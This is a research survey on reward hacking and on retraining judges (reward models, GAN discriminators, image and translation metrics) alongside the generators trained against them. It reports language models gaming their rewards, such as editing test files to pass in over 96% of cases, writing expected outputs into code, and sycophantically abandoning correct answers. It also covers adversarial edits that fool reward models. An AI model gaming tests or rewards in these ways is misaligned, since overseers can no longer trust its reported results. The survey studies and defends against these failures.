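Reward models most resemble quality metrics such as COMET. Both learn from human verdicts on a fixed set of outputs, and both become unreliable as the generator moves away from that set. For both, accuracy on such a set is a poor guide to whether they are safe to train against. Ding and colleagues found that image measures which predicted human ratings well could work badly as training losses. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* that a reward model's benchmark results correlate only weakly with the quality of the policies trained on it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, a conference presentation by another group, reports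 that equally accurate reward models can differ widely in over-optimisation. Baldo and colleagues' two reward models fit this pattern, since they had different flaws despite accuracies of 78.5% and 78.6%.

Hiding a reward model's gradient offers less protection than one might expect. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) edited answers that people had rejected to make a reward model score them above the preferred answers. Swapping word pieces with the help of the gradient succeeded in 95.3% of cases. An attack that used only scores, with a language model proposing plausible replacement words, succeeded in 99.3% and needed about half as many edits on average. However, each attack could score more than 100,000 variants of one answer, far more than a policy explores around any single answer during training.

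The biggest practical difference is how easily people notice the damage. Anyone who reads the source will notice a hotel review in place of a translation. But the counselling model began about 60% of its replies with "Okay", which is harmless in any one reply. When Baldo and colleagues trained the same kind of model to write short stories, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, and a reader would need to see several stories to spot the problem.

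Even careful readers miss some of the damage from reward hacking. Raters may prefer answers that flatter them or hide mistakes, so human ratings are a weaker check on chatbots than on image generators or speech enhancers. The difference is one of degree, since a wrong number in an otherwise fluent translation is also easy to miss.

### Two claims by Leo Gao

In an online comment, Leo Gao resisted applying his paper's results to GANs because the proxy in his experiment had trained only on samples from the original policy, whereas discriminators constantly train on new data. He expected retraining to reduce over-optimisation by making the $\beta$ term smaller. He also thought that mode collapse, in which a GAN produces only a few kinds of output, was largely unrelated to over-optimisation.

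His first point describes the experiment correctly, and both Wolf and colleagues' results and the one-number GAN example support the prediction. But a retrained judge can still be wrong, because new outputs help only if they are labeled correctly. Baldo and colleagues' repaired reward model illustrates the risk of using labels that come partly from the old judge.

The claim about mode collapse is weaker, although there is a good argument for it. Gao's curves show the average score of individual answers, so a policy that always gave one excellent answer to each prompt would have collapsed without being over-optimised. GANs can also lose variety while their discriminators train continuously, as Huang and colleagues' generator did, so outdated training data can't explain the loss in those cases.

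Still, the two problems can have the same cause. A frozen judge rewards a generator for producing only the highest-scoring outputs, and the galactic stories seem to be an example. As they converged on one theme, their score on a separate writing benchmark fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8, so variety and quality declined together. "Largely unrelated" therefore seems too strong for a frozen judge, although Gao is right that one problem can occur without the other.

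### One subject, two communities

In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that reward models and evaluation metrics are nearly the same thing and that researchers in each field rarely read the other's work. Gehrmann took up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and used keywords to classify the works they cited. Less than 10% of the citations were from one field to the other. Keywords are a crude way to sort papers, but the venues of the cited works showed a similar divide.

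Gehrmann illustrates the harm with a reward-model benchmark for translation, in which the judge must pick the translation that people rated higher. Its creators had concluded that difficult cases needed more sophisticated methods, but they hadn't tried any translation metric. Gehrmann tried CometKiwi, a quality estimation metric from 2022 with 550 million weights.

| Accuracy on difficult cases | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
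|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 61% | 77% | 80% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62% | 69% | 76% | 79% |
| CometKiwi | 59% | 68% | 59% | 86% |

This is impressive for such a small and old network, but it supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. CometKiwi clearly won in one translation direction, came within a point of the best in another, and lost badly in both directions into English. It has also fallen behind newer systems, coming last in the 2026 WMT results that Tencent reproduced. Metrics are still worth testing as baselines, because a baseline that needs little compute is useful even when it loses.

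In a separate test on 7,793 summaries, a metric trained for the task was better than GPT-5 and other prompted language models at predicting whether people thought a summary's content came from the source article. Here too, the trained metric had an advantage because its training data came from the same collection as the test summaries.

Gehrmann does not want the fields to merge completely. If everyone trained and evaluated with the same few judges, nobody would have an independent check. In the translation results, metrics that share training data and pretrained networks already overrate outputs that the others score highly. It seems right for the fields to share methods but keep their judges separate.

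### Training the judge against an adversary

Tamber and colleagues go some way towards this by treating reward models and search engines' ranking models as one family of text scorers. They trained both kinds on damaged texts, which shouldn't score higher than the originals. If $y'$ is a damaged version of the answer $y$, the added loss is

$$w\,\max\left(0,\ r(y')-r(y)\right)^2,$$

where $r$ is the score and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. It is zero unless the damage raises the score. The damage included misspellings, gradient-guided swaps and inserted sentences, and the researchers also trained on small shifts in the network's internal representation of words.

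Combining these methods reduced the success rate of gradient-guided swaps against the reward model from 95.3% to 64.7%. Plausible word replacements, which were not part of the training, still succeeded 97.0% of the time, though they needed more edits. Defences against one kind of attack often gave little protection against another. Similarly, training image metrics on attacked images helped but left much of the damage.

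The researchers then trained chatbots with the reward models. As judge, Gemini 3 Flash preferred the chatbot trained with the hardened reward model in about 46% of comparisons and the one trained with the ordinary reward model in 39% to 43%; the rest were ties. The chatbot trained with the hardened model also moved less from its starting point. The gain is small but statistically significant, and it came even though the adversary made scripted edits and never learned from the reward model's responses.

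*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains two models against each other. The Hacker, a language model, learns to get high scores from a frozen reward model. The Auditor, a small network, uses the reward model's internal features to estimate the probability $A$ that an answer is genuinely good. The Hacker gets a bonus for answers that pass the Auditor, while the Auditor trains on answers that people preferred and on suspicious outputs from the Hacker, including older ones that had fooled the Auditor.

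After this contest the researchers freeze the Auditor and train a new policy on the reward

$$R_{\text{gated}}=R\cdot A^{\gamma}.$$

The number $\gamma$ controls how severely doubt reduces the reward. In a test on 500 good answers and 500 exploits with nearly equal raw rewards, the Auditor gave the good ones an average of 0.89 and the exploits 0.21. With $\gamma=2$, an answer at the first average keeps $0.89^2\approx79\%$ of its reward and one at the second keeps $0.21^2\approx4\%$. (The reward has to be positive for this to work, because shrinking a negative reward would raise it.)

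The table gives results for Llama 3.1, an open language model with eight billion parameters. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and test gaming means passing a programming test by tricks such as writing the expected outputs into the code.

| Training | Sycophancy | Answer length in tokens | Test gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
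| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's outputs | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Ordinary reward model with Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The Auditor did better than retraining the reward model on the same Hacker's outputs, with almost no loss of helpfulness. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to checking continuously during training instead of repairing the reward model once. This is not quite convincing, because the Auditor's weights are just as fixed as the retrained reward model's while the final policy trains. More likely, the Auditor does better because it uses information that the reward model holds internally but loses when it reduces an answer to one number. A policy that trained for longer might still find hacks the Auditor misses. Auditors also transferred poorly between test gaming and the other two problems, with detection scores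 of 0.55 to 0.62, where guessing gives 0.5.

### Free labels and human verdicts

The Hacker and Auditor resemble a GAN, but deciding which of the Hacker's outputs are exploits takes some care, since a high-scoring answer may be good. A discriminator never has this problem because its label indicates where an item came from, which the engineer always knows. For instance, *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) labels music from the dataset positive and the policy's own music negative throughout training, without extra work.

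A reward model needs people to judge which answer is better. Baldo and colleagues' policy generated 102,400 replies over 200 updates, 512 per update, and a discriminator could have trained on all of them without these judgments. Having people compare even a tenth of the replies in pairs would have required more than 5,000 new judgments in a single run. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, calls retraining with new human feedback effective but expensive and slow. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a method that trains the reward model and the policy against each other without new human labels at every step. It also warns that two networks adapting to each other may settle on a form of hacking that is harder to detect.

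The discriminator's labels are free, but they don't measure quality. Suppose 10% of the human-written examples are excellent and the policy has improved until 30% of its answers are. The ideal discriminator scores an excellent answer $0.1/(0.1+0.3)=0.25$ and an ordinary one $0.9/(0.9+0.7)\approx0.56$. Further training would make the policy worse by pushing it back towards the examples. An accurate reward model would still score excellent answers higher. Engineers can raise the standard by choosing better examples, such as a stronger model's answers, as some of the methods in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) do, but the quality of the examples still limits the quality of the policy.

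The same pull towards the examples protects against some kinds of hacking. If 1% of human stories and 99% of the policy's contain the word "galactic", an ideal discriminator that used only this word would give stories containing it a score of $0.01/(0.01+0.99)=0.01$. A reward model that scores each story separately can't detect repetition across stories, so it would score the thousandth "galactic" story as highly as the first.

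## Experiments in which the judge is retrained alongside the generator

In *AdvFD* (August 2026), Gao, Zhou and colleagues (a different group from Leo Gao's) came closest to a clean test of whether retraining a judge helps. They trained the same generator against a frozen judge and a retrained one and scored the images with networks that weren't used in training, but they didn't ask people to judge the images.

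### A noise pattern that lowers FID

The researchers began with FD-loss, Yang and colleagues' method of training directly on the Fréchet distance. They froze a small one-step generator with an FID of 3.31 and learned a single noise pattern to add to all its images, trained only to lower FID. The pattern left visible fine-grained artefacts, but FID fell to 2.56. Most attacks use a different pattern for each image, which a generator would find much harder to learn than one fixed pattern.

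The researchers also found a problem in ordinary training, using JiT-B, the smallest of a family of generators that output pixels directly. They trained it on the distance between Inception features. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, that distance fell by 29.4%, while the distance under CLIP, which was not in the loss, rose by 8.5%. They call this Fréchet hacking. Lee and Kim showed with Stable Diffusion that a rising distance doesn't prove that images look worse, but the sample images from FD-loss training do contain obvious artefacts.

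### Two alternating steps

AdvFD keeps the three frozen networks that FD-loss uses (Inception, MAE and SigLIP) and adds a trainable copy of Inception. In the generator's step, all four networks stay fixed while the generator minimises

$$D_{\text{frozen}}+\lambda D_{\text{adaptive}},$$

where $D_{\text{frozen}}$ combines the distances under the three frozen networks, $D_{\text{adaptive}}$ is the distance under the trainable one, and $\lambda$ is a weight. In the judge's step, the generator stays fixed while the trainable network adjusts its features to make $D_{\text{adaptive}}$ larger. The judge's step comes after every second generator step.

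Changing the features can help the Fréchet distance catch faults it would otherwise miss. For example, a generator that outputs +1 and -1 equally often has a distance of 0 from a standard normal distribution. Suppose the network learns to square its input. The generator's outputs then all become 1, while the squares of the real data still vary, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$. The distance is now $(1-1)^2+(\sqrt2-0)^2=2$. The formula still compares only means and standard deviations, but the standard deviations of the squared values differ.

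The judge's step has a loophole too. Multiplying every feature by $c$ multiplies the distance by $c^2$, so the network could raise the distance without limit just by producing larger numbers. Suppose a feature averages 10 on real images and 11 on generated ones, with a standard deviation of 2 on both. The distance is $(10-11)^2+(2-2)^2=1$. Doubling the feature raises it to $(20-22)^2+(4-4)^2=4$, although the doubled feature contains no new information about the images. AdvFD therefore whitens the features, which means shifting and rescaling them by the statistics of the real images:

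$$\bar\psi(x)=\left(\psi(x)-\mu_r\right)\Sigma_r^{-1/2}.$$

Here $\psi(x)$ is the feature vector of image $x$, written as a row, and $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the mean and covariance of the real images' features. In practice the researchers add a small constant to $\Sigma_r$ to avoid dividing by almost zero. In the example, the generated average becomes $(11-10)/2=0.5$ before doubling and $(22-20)/4=0.5$ after it, so the distance is 0.25 either way.

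Without whitening, the trainable network's features grew by several orders of magnitude, the images deteriorated badly, and FID ended at 10.69 instead of 0.79.

### The same network, frozen and retrained

The table compares several ways of training JiT-B. The six-network ratio is Yang and colleagues' measure. The held-out ratio averages only ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, which were not used in the loss. Real validation photographs score 1 on both.

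| Training | FID | Six-network ratio | Held-out ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD-loss | 1.00 | 5.53 | 8.45 |
| FD-loss, trained for as many hours as AdvFD | 1.71 | 7.70 | 8.63 |
| FD-loss and a frozen extra Inception network | 1.62 | 11.02 | 8.71 |
| FD-loss and a retrained extra Inception network (AdvFD) | 0.79 | 3.92 | 6.03 |
| FD-loss and a patch discriminator | 0.90 | 5.57 | 8.90 |
| FD-loss and a distillation critic | 1.77 | 5.90 | 6.75 |

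The extra Inception network improved all three scores when retrained but made them worse when frozen. Longer training doesn't explain the gain. This is good evidence for retraining, but the loss already contained a frozen Inception network, so adding a frozen copy mainly gave similar features more influence. A different frozen network might have helped, but the researchers did not try one.

Retraining the judge is not enough by itself. The patch discriminator, which classifies small regions of an image as real or generated, also trained throughout, but adding it slightly worsened the held-out ratio. The distillation critic, from a method for turning slow diffusion models into fast ones, also learns during training. Its held-out gain, which Gao and colleagues describe as limited, was still about 70% of AdvFD's, although FID got worse.

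AdvFD also depends on the trainable network's initial weights. With random ones, the held-out ratio was 7.63 and the six-network ratio was slightly worse than with FD-loss alone. The researchers think an untrained network tends to raise the distance through superficial details before it learns anything useful about images. The weight $\lambda$ matters too, since doubling it from 0.10 to 0.20 worsened the held-out ratio from 6.03 to 6.74. The researchers seem to have chosen 0.10 partly based on these scores, so the held-out networks had some influence on the method.

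The held-out ratio fell by 41% and 34% on the two larger JiT generators. On the two larger models of pMF, another family of one-step generators, it fell by only about 6% and 7%, perhaps because FD-loss had already brought their ratios down to about 2.7. The best JiT ratio, 2.93, is still far from the 1 that real photographs score. Apart from the researchers' own sample images, all the evidence comes from networks.

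### Retraining a preference model on reference images

Mao, Chen and colleagues collected human judgments in *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025). Their method, Adv-GRPO, fine-tunes the text-to-image generator Stable Diffusion 3 by reinforcement learning, with the preference model PickScore as the judge. Because they had noticed that existing reward models give low scores to many good images, they prepared eight reference images for each prompt and compared the average score of the generated images with that of the references during training. Whenever the generated images scored higher, they took this as a sign of reward hacking and retrained the last two layers of PickScore's image network to tell the two groups apart.

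Flow-GRPO, the comparison method, trains the same generator on PickScore without updating PickScore. The two methods reached almost the same PickScore, 22.82 with Flow-GRPO's frozen judge and 22.78 with Adv-GRPO's retrained one, up from 21.70 before training. But expert evaluators preferred the Adv-GRPO images for quality in 70.0% of comparisons. Retraining did not remove all of PickScore's biases, since the Adv-GRPO images were more attractive than the original generator's but still lost some image quality.

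The paper reports an even higher win rate over Flow-GRPO, 85.3% for aesthetics, when the reward was the accuracy of text in the images. That figure is weak evidence about the effect of retraining, because the researchers could not retrain the program that reads the text. Instead, they added a fixed reward for similarity to the reference images, measured with CLIP.

In another version, the judge was a small trainable head on top of a frozen DINOv2. The head scored the whole image and some randomly chosen patches. Experts preferred this version's images to the original generator's for aesthetics in 72.4% of comparisons. Compared with images from a generator trained on plain DINO similarity to the references, they preferred this version's 66.3% of the time for quality and 75.2% for aesthetics.

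The reference images came from another image generator, Qwen-Image. The judge therefore learned to distinguish one model's images from another's, and some of the improvement probably came from making Stable Diffusion 3 more like Qwen-Image. In the PickScore comparison, the frozen-judge run had no access to the reference images, so the two runs differed in the information available as well as in whether the judge was updated. A better control would train PickScore once on the references and the generator's initial images, then freeze it. Experts preferred the DINO version to ordinary supervised fine-tuning in more than 70% of comparisons, which suggests that good examples alone don't account for the gain.

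The number of votes behind these percentages is also unclear. The main text mentions 12,000 judgments by 12 experts, while the appendix describes three annotations for each of 100 questions, or 300 in total. If the lower count is correct, each of the ten comparisons could have as few as 30 votes.

A similar method, GAN-RM, needs only 500 reference images. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Fake it till You Make it*, took them from JourneyDB, a collection of images made with the generator Midjourney. They trained a judge to distinguish these from their own generator's outputs, used it to pick the best and worst of ten images per prompt, fine-tuned the generator on the pairs, and repeated this with a new judge. Over three rounds, the FID of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 72.06 to 66.20, then 64.98, then 63.61. Fourteen volunteers preferred the fine-tuned model's images to the original's in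 74.4% of comparisons. But about 70% of the drop in FID came in the first round, before any retraining, and the researchers did not test a judge that stayed frozen for all three rounds.

### A retrained judge can still fail

A video experiment shows that regularly updating the judge doesn't always prevent collapse. *CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Wan2.1, an open text-to-video model, against a judge that scores the unfinished, still noisy video. With a frozen judge, the average reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742 over 1,000 steps, while the amount of motion, measured by the automatic benchmark VBench, fell from 68 to 28 and image quality from 67.9 to 64.2.

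They then retrained the judge alongside the generator. At the lower of two learning rates, motion rose to 90 by step 300 but fell to 19 by step 750, so the videos were even more static than with the frozen judge. The higher learning rate led to the same collapse sooner.

CoRe, their final method, changes what the generator optimises. If $\ell_{\text{real}}$ and $\ell_{\text{gen}}$ are the judge's scores for a real and a generated video with the same prompt, the main term in the generator's loss is

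$$\max(0,\ \ell_{\text{real}}-\ell_{\text{gen}}).$$

This term is zero once the generated video scores as high as the real one, so the generator gains nothing from a higher score. Another term keeps the generated video's features close to those of the real video. At step 600, the motion score was 87, and the average of six VBench scores was 84.05, compared with 81.38 for the original model and 73.42 for the collapsed run. The published comparison includes no CoRe scores after step 600, so a slower collapse remains possible.

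The judge in CoRe also trains on real videos labelled as poor, for example because they barely move. It has to score good real videos above both generated videos and poor real ones. Recognising real footage isn't enough to separate good real videos from poor ones, so the judge also learns something about quality. Somebody has to label the real videos, but only once, because new labels aren't needed as the generator changes.

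### Playing along with a live melody

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* describes a policy that accompanies a live melody with chords, choosing each chord before it receives the next melody note. The main reward comes from frozen networks trained to recognise which chords go with which melody. When trained on this reward, the policy came to repeat a few simple chords that fit almost any melody. A penalty for more than four repetitions in a row did not prevent this.

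The researchers then added a discriminator that compares the policy's chord sequences with those in songs. If $D$ is its estimated probability that a sequence comes from a song, the policy receives the additional reward

$$R_{\text{adv}}=-\log(1-D).$$

A sequence rated 0.1 gets a reward of about 0.11, and one rated 0.9 gets about 2.3. The discriminator doesn't receive the melody. When the researchers included it, variety and harmony both got worse, perhaps because the discriminator could memorise particular pairs of melody and chords.

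A discriminator that improves too fast gives every output of the policy nearly the same low reward. The researchers therefore updated the discriminator once every five policy updates for the first 200 policy updates. After that, they updated it only when $R_{\text{adv}}$ averaged more than 1 over the last three policy updates. A reward of 1 corresponds to $D=1-e^{-1}\approx0.63$, so the discriminator stayed frozen until it misclassified the policy's outputs fairly often. Over 1,000 policy updates, they updated the discriminator only 67 times.

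The table gives results on melodies from the test set. Harmony is the share of time that the melody note belongs to the chord. The variety score estimates how many distinct patterns the chord sequences contain.

| System | Harmony | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with the discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
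| Chords from the original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost variety without reducing harmony, and the gain in variety was consistent across three training runs with different random seeds. With GRPO in place of the original reinforcement learning algorithm, variety rose from 16.9 to 26.6. The variety score uses features from one of the networks in the reward, so it is not an independent check. The experiment compares a retrained discriminator only with no discriminator, and therefore does not show how well a frozen one would have done.

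Twelve experienced musicians played with the supervised system, an earlier reinforcement learning system called ReaLchords, and the new system. They rated the new system highest on average, on a five-point scale, for how well the harmony matched, how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for speed of adaptation and control. One musician complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords". The discriminator alone can't be credited for these ratings, because ReaLchords not only lacked it but had also trained on only one of the three song collections and lacked another term that encourages variety. The musicians did not try the version that differed from the new system only in having no discriminator.

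The discriminator could not replace the hand-written rules. When the researchers removed all the rule-based penalties, the policy produced invalid sequences, such as chords that continued without having started. Restoring just the penalty for invalid output fixed this. Doubling the weight of the discriminator's reward lowered the harmony score from 0.497 to 0.456, because the policy relied less on the melody.

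### Translating video subtitles

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RIVAL*, trained a reward model to prefer GPT-4o's English translations of colloquial Chinese subtitles from the video site Bilibili over those of a smaller language model. On test data, the reward model was right 99.5% of the time. But when they trained the smaller model on this reward, it learned to add content that wasn't in the original. The reward kept rising, while the ratings GPT-4o gave its translations improved at first and then declined.

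RIVAL trains the two models alternately. After each round of training, the smaller model translates the subtitles again, and RIVAL trains the reward model to score GPT-4o's translations higher than these new ones and some from earlier rounds. GPT-4o rated the results from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and style, and the table shows the average.

| Training | GPT-4o's rating | COMETKiwi |
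|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.13 | 64.03 |
| Supervised training on GPT-4o's translations | 3.46 | 65.89 |
| First reward model | 3.26 | 65.22 |
| Reward model retrained once | 3.68 | 66.27 |
| Reward model retrained twice | 3.53 | 66.49 |

The first retraining improved the model beyond what supervised training had achieved. After the second, GPT-4o's rating fell while the COMETKiwi score rose slightly. Li and colleagues suspect that a reward based only on preferences leaves a translator too free to drift, so they also trained the reward model to predict BLEU scores, which ties it to the wording of the reference.

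They tested adding BLEU prediction on WMT data but not on the subtitles, so whether it would have prevented the second-round decline there is unknown. On Chinese-to-English WMT data, BLEU fell from 28.32 in the first round to 26.73 in the third with preferences alone. With BLEU prediction added, it rose from 29.52 to 33.42, which is unsurprising because the reward was partly designed to imitate BLEU. COMETKiwi is a better measure of the benefit, and its third-round difference was small, 73.61 against 73.28.

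For the subtitles, GPT-4o supplied the preferred translations and also graded the results, so a model could score well by imitating GPT-4o's style without translating any better. GPT-4o gave its own translations an almost perfect 4.00. Three people rated some of the translations to check the grading. Their average ratings were close to GPT-4o's, but they did not compare the retrained systems with the alternatives side by side.

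### Adding a discriminator to a pass-or-fail reward

Mathematics gives a cleaner test of a retrained reward model because answers are right or wrong. In *Cooper* (2025), a language model trained against a frozen reward model reached about 58% accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, then dropped below 52% around step 120 as its reward jumped to nearly 1. With a reward model that kept updating, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%, so retraining prevented the collapse but hardly raised peak accuracy.

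Exact checks have gaps of their own. A program can pass its tests and still be unpleasant to work with, and a model may find a way to pass without solving the problem. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, combined a pass-or-fail reward with a discriminator trained on human-written text. The policy's reward is

$$R=\text{pass}\times D,$$

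where "pass" is 1 or 0 and $D$ is the discriminator's probability that a person wrote the output. Both networks train throughout.

Multiplying the two rewards instead of adding them matters when cheating is easy. Suppose a cheating solution passes (reward 1) with $D=0.02$, while an honest attempt fails (reward 0) with $D=0.6$. Adding the rewards would give the cheating solution 1.02 and the honest attempt 0.6. Multiplying them gives 0.02 and 0, so cheating has almost no advantage over an honest failure, and an honest solution that passes with $D=0.6$ earns thirty times as much as the cheating one.

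Training the generator alongside the judge raised accuracy from 50% to 65% on a set of buggy Python programs with human fixes, while keeping the edits about as small as those in the human fixes. Training on the tests alone reached similar accuracy, but the model learned to rewrite whole programs despite instructions in the prompt not to.

Short stories have no exact test, so a frozen language model was used to judge whether each story passed, by comparing it with a human one. Training with both this judge and the discriminator raised the generator's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, as measured by a stronger judge, GPT-5.5. Training on the frozen judge alone gave a marginally higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. Adding the discriminator kept the mix of tones and styles closer to that of the human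 stories.

When Damani and colleagues first gave the discriminator full stories, it mostly used length to tell people's stories from the model's, and the length of the model's stories swung up and down during training. They solved this by giving the discriminator short summaries of plot, style and tone instead. They say they reduced the instability of this kind of training but did not eliminate it.

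In their last experiment, the model was given an arithmetic puzzle and returned both its solution and the file of tests, so it could cheat by editing the tests. With the tests as the only reward, it cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. With the discriminator, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1%, while true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. The discriminator probably learned to recognise cheating once it became common.

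The result is better than the theory predicts. The example solutions came from another language model, o4-mini, and 10% of them contained cheating. If the policy cheats in 90% of its passing outputs, an ideal discriminator that considers only cheating gives the cheating outputs a score of $0.1/(0.1+0.9)=0.1$, which discourages cheating. But if the policy cheats in only 1%, the score is $0.1/(0.1+0.01)\approx0.91$, which encourages cheating until it reaches 10% again. The real discriminator evidently did not behave this way, but relying on that would be risky. Removing cheating from the examples would be safer.

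### How the designs differ

| Method | Positive examples | When the judge updates | What stays fixed | Main check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvFD | Photographs | After every second generator update | Three feature networks | Three held-out networks |
| Adv-GRPO with PickScore | Images from Qwen-Image | When generated images outscore the references | Most of PickScore | 12 experts |
| GAN-RM | Images from Midjourney | Before each round | The 500 target images | Automatic scores and 14 volunteers |
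| CoRe | Good real videos | Ten times per generator update | Pairs of good and poor real videos | Automatic benchmark |
| Music accompaniment | Chords from songs | When the policy's recent rewards are high | Harmony networks and rules | Automatic scores and 12 musicians |
| RIVAL | Translations by GPT-4o, or WMT references | Between rounds | BLEU as an optional target | GPT-4o and translation metrics |
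| *Right in the Right Way* | Human fixes and stories; o4-mini's puzzle solutions | Throughout training | Tests, or a frozen story judge | Correct tests and GPT-5.5 |

The positive examples limit what a generator can gain from a retrained judge. In four of these experiments, some or all of the positive examples came from another AI model, so the judge reflects that model's outputs more than people's opinions. Such examples are cheap, and they can work well while the other model is better than the generator being trained. But retraining the judge will not correct the other model's faults, because the judge keeps learning to treat them as desirable.

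The music discriminator trained 67 times in 1,000 policy updates, while CoRe's judge trained ten times for every update of its generator. This difference is probably due to the size of the part that learns. The music discriminator is a complete eight-layer network, so frequent updates could soon let it separate songs from generated chords almost perfectly, leaving the policy with no useful reward. CoRe trains only a small head on features from the video generator. Adv-GRPO's DINO version also trains a small head on a frozen network, with the same ten-to-one schedule. A small head has less capacity to separate the two groups, so frequent updates do less harm.

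A discriminator also needs a separate measure of task success alongside it in the objective. When Damani and colleagues trained on the discriminator alone, the model learned to make small, human-looking edits but became no better at fixing bugs. The fixed part of the objective must be sound, but it can have blind spots too. AdvFD still relies on three frozen networks for most of its loss, and in the story experiment the frozen judge decided which stories passed.

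Of the three experiments in which people compared outputs, only Adv-GRPO tested a retrained judge against a frozen version of itself. Its result favours retraining, but the retrained judge also learned from extra reference images. AdvFD avoids this problem because its frozen and retrained versions used the same photographs and started from the same network. Showing people images from those two runs would be an easy way to find out whether the improvement on held-out networks is visible to them.

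## What a retrained judge forgets, misses or overfits

Engineers usually retrain a judge on the generator's latest outputs. This keeps the judge up to date, but it can make the judge worse at classifying outputs that it got right a few hundred updates earlier.

### Forgetting

Neural networks that learn one task after another tend to get worse at the earlier ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In 2018 two groups independently pointed out that this affects GANs, because each new version of the generator gives the discriminator a slightly different task.

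Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training Is a Continual Learning Problem*, used a toy dataset of eight clusters of points arranged in a circle. The generator put nearly all its points in one cluster until the discriminator learned to reject them, then moved to another. It eventually went around the circle and back to the first cluster, where the discriminator by then accepted its points again. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, saw the same circling. In their run, the discriminator at update 3,500 classified the generator's points from update 3,000 as real.

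Liang and colleagues also measured forgetting without a generator reacting to the discriminator. They trained a GAN on handwritten digits, saved a set of 70,000 generated images at regular intervals, and then trained a fresh discriminator on these sets in order. After each new set, the discriminator's accuracy on the previous one dropped steeply.

The one-number GAN, where all the real data sit at 0, shows why old outputs help. Suppose the generator currently outputs +1. A judge that only has to score 0 above +1 can use a score that falls steadily from left to right. Thanh-Tung and Tran proved that, at least for a small network, the best judge of this kind always has that shape. Such a judge scores -1, where the generator may have been earlier, above the real data. If the judge also trains on one old output at -1, it has to score both +1 and -1 below the real data, so the score peaks at 0.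 In their experiment, this single old example was enough for the generator to settle near 0, with small fluctuations.

Whether replaying old outputs works for images is less obvious. Thanh-Tung and Tran doubted it, because the number of samples needed to represent a distribution grows exponentially with its dimensions. Liang and colleagues noted that an earlier method filled half of every discriminator batch with old outputs, which left less room for current ones. They preferred a penalty from continual learning, the field that studies how networks can learn new tasks without losing old ones:

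$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i S_i\left(\theta_i-\bar\theta_i\right)^2 .$$

Here $\theta_i$ is one of the discriminator's weights, $\bar\theta_i$ is an average of its past values, and $S_i$ estimates how much the discriminator's earlier performance depended on it. This slows changes to important weights and leaves the rest free to change. Since early discriminators are poor, the method also discounts old information. In one of the best settings, it updated its record every 10 steps and multiplied the old record by 0.99, so information lost half its influence after about 690 steps.

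On the eight clusters, this setting raised the average Inception score from 2.84 to 7.67 and slowed training by about 16%. Real data score about 7.87. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the penalty lowered the FID of an ordinary DCGAN from 41.44 to 34.84. It lowered the FID of a slope-limited Wasserstein GAN only from 30.23 to 29.67, probably because limiting the slope already reduces forgetting. Thanh-Tung and Tran found that gradient penalties tend to make each real example a local peak of the score. Such a peak is useful wherever the generator's outputs are, so training on new outputs doesn't erase it.

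Chen, Zhai and Houlsby (2018), in *Self-Supervised GAN to Counter Forgetting*, gave the discriminator a second task that never changes, predicting whether a real image was rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. They first tried this on a classifier that learned to pick out one CIFAR-10 class at a time and switched class every 1,000 updates. Its accuracy fell almost to chance at each switch without the rotation task, but kept improving with it. The table shows the best FID from three GAN training runs.

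| Images | Ordinary discriminator | With rotation task |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.7 | 17.1 |
| ImageNet (varied photographs) | 56.7 | 47.6 |
| Bedrooms | 16.0 | 13.7 |
| Celebrity faces | 23.8 | 26.1 |

Chen and colleagues think rotation prediction didn't help with faces because the images were too simple and their orientation too uninformative. We can't tell from the FID results how much of the gain elsewhere came from less forgetting, since predicting rotations may just teach the discriminator better features.

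### A hidden copy of the input

A judge can also keep training on current outputs and still let a flaw through. CycleGAN, a 2017 method, learns to convert images between two collections without matched pairs, for example aerial photographs and street maps. One generator $F$ turns a photograph $x$ into a map, and another generator $G$ turns the map back into a photograph. Two discriminators check that the maps and photographs look real, and a reconstruction loss,

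$$\lVert G(F(x))-x\rVert,$$

is meant to ensure that the map preserves the content of the photograph. But many photographs fit the same map, because a map doesn't record the colour of a roof or the position of every tree. Perfect reconstruction from an ordinary map is impossible.

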